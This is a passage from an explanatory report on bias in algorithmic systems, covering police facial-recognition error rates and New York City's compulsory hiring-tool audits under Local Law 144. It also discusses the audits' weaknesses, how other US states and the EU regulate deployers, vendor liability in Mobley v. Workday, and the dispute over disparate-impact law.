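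The Home Office also requested an inspection of how police use the results. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that inspectors found the algorithm still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. Users had also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The laboratory's photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, so its error rates may not apply to searches like these.

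#### Live cameras and officers' choices

False alerts from live cameras are now rare. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were correct, and that the alerts led to 962 arrests. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black or other ethnic minority people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. As in the Bridges case, interpreting this requires knowing the ethnic mix of the people scanned. If half were from ethnic minorities, chance alone would produce eight or more such alerts out of ten about 5% of the time, or about 1% of the time if the share was 40%.

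Watchlist size matters as well as the threshold, because each extra face is another chance of a wrong match. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of volunteers walking through real crowds in London and Cardiff. Police guidance suggests keeping false alerts below 1 in 1,000 passers-by in most situations. With a threshold of 50 and 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the estimated false alert rate was 1 in 1,900 overall but about 1 in 375 for Black women. With 1,800 faces, the rate for Black women fell to about 1 in 3,700.

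The laboratory considers the system equitable at a threshold of 55, even with 18,000 faces, because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. This is weak reassurance because only three volunteers caused any false alerts at that setting. One of them was a Black woman. Based on her alerts, the estimated false alert rate for her group is about 1 in 1,200, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true rate could easily exceed the recommended limit.

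Testing the software also cannot show whom officers choose to scan. In 2025 South Wales Police used a phone version of NeoFace on 271 people, including two children under ten. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports, again from the Guardian, that ethnic minorities make up about 7% of the area's population and 11% of people arrested there. An unbiased algorithm would not have changed this disparity. The force says the figures raise concerns and is reviewing its approach.

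### What an earlier test could have found

Most of these problems came to light during use, but cheap tests could probably have exposed many of them beforehand.

| System | Problem that emerged in use | Possible earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | False alerts, often from poor photographs | Have employees who are not on the watchlist walk past the cameras, and include blurred photographs in the list |
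| Health score | Black patients sicker at the same score | Compare last year's scores with patients' test results |
| Smart Check | New bias after the correction | Run the corrected model on recent applications left out of its training, and count flags by sex, nationality and both combined |
| Police database | Blurred pictures and weak checks | Repeat the laboratory test with poor pictures, and see whether investigators catch planted wrong matches |

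The test for Smart Check is the least certain to have worked, because recent applications might still have differed from those in the pilot. No test of software could have predicted which people South Wales officers would stop. A deployer can find bias in its employees' decisions only by recording those decisions, preferably during a small pilot.

### Who could stop the system

Finding a fault helped only when someone with the power to act was willing to accept the losses. Amsterdam controlled the model, the pilot and the decision whether to continue, and it gave up a project that had taken years. Rite Aid's managers could have switched off their system, but they did not collect the figures that would have given them a reason to. A hospital could have stopped using the health score, but only the developer could change what the score predicted.

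The British police had test results and the authority to act on them, and for about a month they did so by using a higher threshold. But the council that raised the threshold answered to forces that wanted more leads, and the people facing false matches had no say. All 43 forces in England and Wales share the database, so reversing the increase restored the bias in all of them. Local forces can decide differently about their own cameras. Essex Police paused live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government announced plans for an independent watchdog.

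### Measuring whether audits prevent harm

Four cases are too few to show how often audits work, especially since these became public through a lawsuit, a regulator, academics and journalists. A hospital that finds and fixes a fault before launch has little reason to publish the result. Organisations that never test have no results to publish, and their failures may go unnoticed. Published cases therefore leave out both successes and failures, and nobody knows which they leave out more often.

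In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited three companies' software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, and published the error rates. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later tested new versions and found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen at all three companies, from 20.8% to 1.5% in Microsoft's case. Two companies that the first audit had not covered had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for the same group. This suggests that public criticism prompted the improvements, although nobody had measured those two companies at the start. Both audits examined developers rather than deployers, and they measured errors on test photographs, not harm to people.

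The health score study comes closer to a deployer's audit, because the researchers used a hospital's own records and measured the disparity before and after a change to the score's target. The police threshold also allows a before-and-after comparison. Raising it reduced the bias, but the bias returned at the lower setting, so the improvement depended on the police keeping the threshold high.

A stronger study would compare deployers that audit with similar ones that do not. Suppose 40 hospitals buy the same screener. Researchers could choose 20 at random to audit it before launch, while the other 20 follow their usual procedures and audit it six months later. After six months, managers who do not know which hospitals had done the audit would read a sample of rejected applications from all 40. If the first 20 had wrongly rejected fewer people, and the gap between groups was smaller, the audits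 would be the likely reason. The researchers should also count the hospitals that found a fault and launched anyway.

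## Legal duties and the record of New York's compulsory audits

New York City has come closest to a large-scale trial of bias audits. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain hiring tools to obtain an outside audit every year and publish the results. The city set up no control group, so nobody can measure how much discrimination the law has prevented. But researchers have examined the published audits, and New York State has examined how the city enforces the law.

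### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The law covers tools whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined "substantially assists or replaces" narrowly in its rules. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

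If the hospital were in New York, the law would cover its screener, because applications that score below 50 get an automatic rejection. But if recruiters rated every application themselves and gave the score no more weight than their own rating, the hospital could use the same software without an audit.

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The law does not require any test for bias by age or disability.

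For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead counts how many people in each group scored above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. This can hide a gap at the cut-off the employer really uses, as in these invented figures:

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median of 55 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Score of 70 or more | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.50 |

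The employer is only required to publish the first row. If it interviews only people who score 70 or more, group B's applicants are half as likely to get an interview, but the audit shows perfect equality.

The published summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose group is unknown. An auditor who leaves out the ratio for a group below 2% of the data must still give the group's numbers, so that readers can calculate it. The employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool, but a general notice on its careers page is enough.

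That notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process. Under the city's rules, an employer does not have to offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this provision by describing it as a right to "opt out".

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The city's rules include an example audit of a hypothetical tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women score above the median, an impact ratio of 0.33. The groups contain 16 and 12 people, so chance might explain the gap. But an employer with thousands of applicants and the same ratio could also publish the table and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other laws against discrimination would still apply.

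### What the published audits contain

The city keeps no public register of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching websites for them. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios appeared in the results by race or by race and sex combined, and none in the overall comparison of men with women. An earlier study of 13 audit reports seemed more reassuring because 96% of its 386 ratios were above 0.8.

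The two findings are compatible. An audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. The top group in each set has a ratio of 1, which leaves 20 that could fall below 0.8. If each of those had an independent 4% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one low ratio would be:

1 − 0.96²⁰ = 56%

A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence against a tool. Mostly good ratios are not strong evidence for it either, because one bad ratio can affect thousands of applicants.

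Missing data make the results harder still to interpret. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and several audits lacked this information for a large majority of applicants. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated worst-case bounds, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% if applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

The 70% figure overstates the likely problem, because the worst case cannot be true of all the groups at once. But the published ratios are still too uncertain to rule out bias in most of the tools.

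Many audits also lacked basic facts. In 86% of them, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires audits to include. They could not identify the job in 62%, though the law does not require audits to state it. Readers of those audits cannot make the job-by-job comparison that exposed adverse impact in the pymetrics data. Some auditors also misapplied the formula for impact ratios. Dividing a group's rate by the highest rate cannot produce a ratio above 1, yet 54% of audits contained one.

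### Other employers' data and random numbers

An audit under Local Law 144 may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data, but the rules set no minimum share of the data that it must contribute. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit based entirely on other employers' applicants.

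Suppose other employers supply data on 20,000 White and 20,000 Black applicants, and the tool passes half of each group. One more employer adds 200 White applicants, of whom 100 pass, and 200 Black applicants, all of whom fail. The combined result is:

(10,000 ÷ 20,200) ÷ (10,100 ÷ 20,200) = 0.99

This employer could post a ratio of 0.99 on its website even if its own screener had rejected every Black applicant. Readers could not detect this from the published counts, which are not broken down by employer.

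Gerchick and colleagues found many identical figures in several reports from different employers. They thought that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had probably posted results from the same analysis in their reports on tools from the vendor HireVue. The rules permit shared analyses, so this was not necessarily wrongdoing. But an applicant to one of these companies could not tell how much of the audit concerned that company.

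When there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data. About 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function in Python. Such an audit can't detect bias in the real tool, because if the groups are large, about half of each group will score above the median and every ratio will be close to 1. In another audit, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

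Test data can be useful when they pass through the real system, as the hospital's matched applications do. The city could have required auditors to run test applications through the tool with the employer's settings, but its rules require only that the auditor explain how the test data were produced and why real data were not used.

### Audits done for show

An audit can improve a company's reputation without protecting anyone, which critics call audit washing. Gerchick and colleagues describe one audit, based only on test data, with a dashboard that rated results green, yellow or red and rated every one green. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

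One auditor labelled tools as having "passed", even in some audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an auditor that passes a tool is applying its own standard.

A company could also choose its data to get a good result. Suppose a tool has an even chance of producing an audit with no ratio below 0.8 on any one set of data. An employer that tries five independent sets, perhaps from different years or types of job, has a 97% chance of finding at least one clean result to publish:

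1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%

There is no evidence of how often New York employers do this, but auditors were worried about it. In interviews that Groves and colleagues published in 2024, auditors described serious difficulty getting the data they needed and feared that the law was vague enough for dishonest companies to cherry-pick results.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit with the enforcing agency in a public register, keep old audits available, and state the tool's version number. They had seen employers and auditors replace an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. They also want auditors to measure gaps between groups at the cut-offs employers use.

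A register would stop employers from quietly replacing a bad audit, but they could still try several sets of data before filing an audit. To prevent that, employers would have to register the jobs, dates and cut-off before the auditor sees any results, much as medical researchers register a trial before it begins.

### Employers that published nothing

Most employers seem to have published no audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool.

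The 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have sent their notices by email. An employer may have decided that its tool falls outside the law because a recruiter's opinion carries as much weight as the score. Two employers can use the same software and reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit, and outsiders cannot check how much weight each gives the score. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody can tell from a missing audit whether the employer has complied.

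Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit with a low ratio might help prompt one.

If employers with poor results are less likely to publish, the audits that researchers can find will make hiring tools look fairer than they are. *Null Compliance* suggests this as one explanation for the high ratios. An employer might also respond to a poor audit by changing how it uses the tool so that the law no longer applies. Applicants might benefit if a recruiter then gave proper attention to each application, but not if the employer had only changed how it described the process.

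Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to stop using the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it. Whether this reduced discrimination depends on what replaced the tools, because human recruiters are biased too and the law does not require audits of their decisions.

### How the city enforced the law

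The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints. Mayuga (2025), then its commissioner, told a City Council committee in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task when the law passed. She said it had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach".

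In *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, its official page about the law, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites people to report an employer that used a tool without an audit. But an applicant who never received a notice would probably not know that the employer had used one.

People who tried to complain might not have got through. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of those calls never reached the Department.

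The Department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The Department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

The Department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCI Consulting expects stronger and more structured enforcement. DCI conducts the bias audits that the law requires, so it benefits if employers expect this too.

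The Department has since had a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the FTC. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the mayor has increased the Department's budget and staff, and a new research division can support investigations that depend on data. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy, set out in autumn 2026, emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

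Better enforcement should lead to more audits and fewer gaps in them, but it will not fix the weaknesses in the rules themselves. An inspector can penalise an employer for a missing table but not for an impact ratio of 0.33, and must accept a pooled audit that reveals almost nothing about the employer if it follows the rules.

### Deployers' duties outside New York

Few other places have copied New York's compulsory audit. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes newer laws in Illinois and Connecticut that rely on notices and ordinary discrimination law instead. Colorado has moved in the same direction. The table shows the position in December 2026.

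| Law | Applies from | Must the deployer test for bias? | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California employment rules | 1 October 2025 | No, but testing counts as evidence | Keep records for four years |
| Illinois HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | No | Avoid discriminatory effects; tell employees about AI |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | No | Give notice; explain adverse decisions; allow correction and human review |
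| Connecticut SB5 | 1 October 2027 | No, but testing can count as evidence | Give written notice of the tool, its purpose and its data |
| US health-care rule under section 1557 | 1 May 2025 | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination | Identify patient-care tools that use race, sex, age or similar data |
| EU AI Act, for hiring and other listed uses | 2 December 2027 | No general duty, but must monitor the system | Human oversight, logs and notices |

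Colorado made the largest change. Its 2024 AI Act would have required deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, run a risk-management programme and assess each high-risk system every year. Before those duties took effect, SB 26-189 replaced them with rights for individuals to learn that a system helped to decide their case, correct wrong data and ask for a person to review an adverse decision. The state's ordinary discrimination laws still apply, so an employer remains responsible for unlawful results even though it does not have to check for them.

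When Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act, he complained that it regulated the results of using AI whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. Businesses also objected to its cost and vague terms, which burden small firms most. The new law is cheaper to follow, but individual rights do little to expose a pattern. For example, a nurse can correct a misread certificate in her own application without learning that the parser misreads every certificate from the same country.

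Illinois bars employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group. The law applies to most employers with even one employee in the state, and covers AI features in general office software as well as hiring products. Cunningham and Witt report that, as of June 2026, the state had postponed its detailed rules on notices. The legal duties already apply, so employers have to decide for themselves what an adequate notice contains.

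California has a second set of rules, on privacy. From January 2027, larger businesses must tell people before using automated technology to make significant decisions about them, including hiring decisions, and must usually let them opt out. A business need not offer the opt-out for hiring if the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate, both of which would be hard to show without testing.

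The US health-care rule covers tools that support decisions about patients, but not a hospital's recruitment screener. A hospital has to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use data such as race, sex or age, and then reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Checking inputs alone can miss biased tools, because the health score that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race.

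In the EU, the main duty to examine data for bias falls on the developer. A deployer must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and watch for risks. A deployer that controls the input data must also ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. These duties and the assessment under Article 27 were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them.

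The monitoring a deployer must do might expose bias that the developer's tests missed, but only if the deployer counts results by group. The AI Act does not specify how often deployers should do this.

### Why buying from a vendor does not remove liability

US discrimination law applies to an employer's selection decisions whether a manager or a purchased program makes them. An employer can ask its vendor to cover the cost of a lawsuit, but a rejected applicant can still sue the employer. British judges took a similar view of public bodies in the Bridges case. Rite Aid's vendor had used its contract to disclaim responsibility for errors.

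*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, tests whether applicants can sue the vendor too. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and that its screening tools discriminated against him. Workday denies this and argues that its customers make the hiring decisions.

In July 2024 the judge allowed the main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Under that theory, Workday could be liable for rejecting applicants if employers had handed that job to it. The judge dismissed a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling established that Workday's software discriminated against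 anyone.

Making vendors liable as well as employers would give applicants a second defendant and vendors a stronger reason to test their products and share the results. When many employers use the same tool, a claim against its vendor would also work better than hundreds of separate lawsuits, because one vendor may hold records from every employer that rejected the same person.

New York's law does not directly involve vendors. *Null Compliance* explains that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere. Employers therefore have to obtain audits of systems whose data and code they may never have seen.

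### Whether an audit helps or hurts in court

Employers' lawyers have to consider the legal consequences if an audit finds bias. Under Connecticut's new law, an employer cannot defend itself by blaming the tool, but a court may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias. Under California's more detailed rules, a court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. An audit should therefore help the employer if it was careful and led to a repair, but not if its figures are meaningless.

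Publishing an audit can also expose an employer to legal risk. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish an audit under a state or local law. A rejected applicant could use a low impact ratio on a company's website as the starting point for a discrimination claim. An employer might therefore prefer to skip the audit and not know the result, especially when the fine is small.

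However, not knowing the ratios is a poor defence in a lawsuit, because the applicant's lawyers can usually demand the employer's records and do the calculation themselves. By then the screener may have been rejecting people for years.

An employer runs the greatest legal risk when it finds a problem and doesn't fix it. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, an applicant can win even against a job-related procedure by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. If the hospital's analyst had reported that entering foreign certificates by hand would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 0.98, and the managers had ignored this, the applicant's lawyers would want to show the report to the court.

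DLA Piper suggests that outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which can keep their advice confidential. This may encourage an employer to look for problems honestly. But the employer generally cannot keep an audit secret and also rely on it in court as proof of good conduct. Privilege also doesn't help the public, who see only the summary the city requires.

Employers can also break the law by how they respond to an audit. In 2003 the city of New Haven gave its firefighters promotion exams, then discarded the results because almost all the successful candidates were White. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have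 a fair chance.

That distinction favours testing before launch. A hospital that repairs its parser before anyone applies takes nothing away from any particular candidate. If it tells people they passed and then throws out the results because of their race, they may sue.

### The dispute over disparate-impact law

Most of the audits in New York measure disparate impact, which the US government now opposes in principle as a basis for liability. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to stop prioritizing enforcement of disparate-impact liability. According to the order, such liability pushes employers to consider race and balance their workforce to avoid lawsuits, when they should judge people individually on merit.

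The EEOC then closed most of its pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding, such as police forces. In an executive order that month, the president criticised Colorado's 2024 act, saying its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results. The government's later moves against the EEOC guidelines and employers' workforce reports were part of the same campaign.

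Defenders of disparate-impact law start from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had openly kept Black workers out of its better jobs. When the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company began to require a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for those jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than White workers, and the company had not shown that they predicted job performance. The Supreme Court unanimously held the requirements unlawful, without deciding that the company intended to discriminate.

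Civil-rights groups argue that AI makes this protection more important, because a model has no intentions that an applicant could prove in court. If only deliberate discrimination were unlawful, it would be hard to challenge a screener that rejected every applicant with a foreign certificate, even if the certificate's format had nothing to do with the job.

They also argue that a president cannot repeal an act of Congress, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. The government's constitutional argument is a more serious threat, because a court that accepted it could strike down the statute itself.

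The government's objection is reasonable for some responses to an audit. An employer that sees a ratio of 0.78 might add points to the scores of one race until the ratio reaches 0.80, which treats individuals unequally and is already illegal. The objection applies less well to other repairs. Fixing a parser so that it reads foreign certificates correctly, or a screener so that its results no longer change when a name changes, makes the assessment of each applicant more accurate, which employers who care only about merit should want.

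States have also kept their own laws. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact, which cover automated hiring tools.

The federal retreat matters more for police forces and other bodies that receive federal grants. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that individuals could not sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules attached to federal funding. Only the government could enforce them, and the Justice Department has now removed its own version. A resident harmed by a biased police system would have to prove intentional discrimination or rely on state law.
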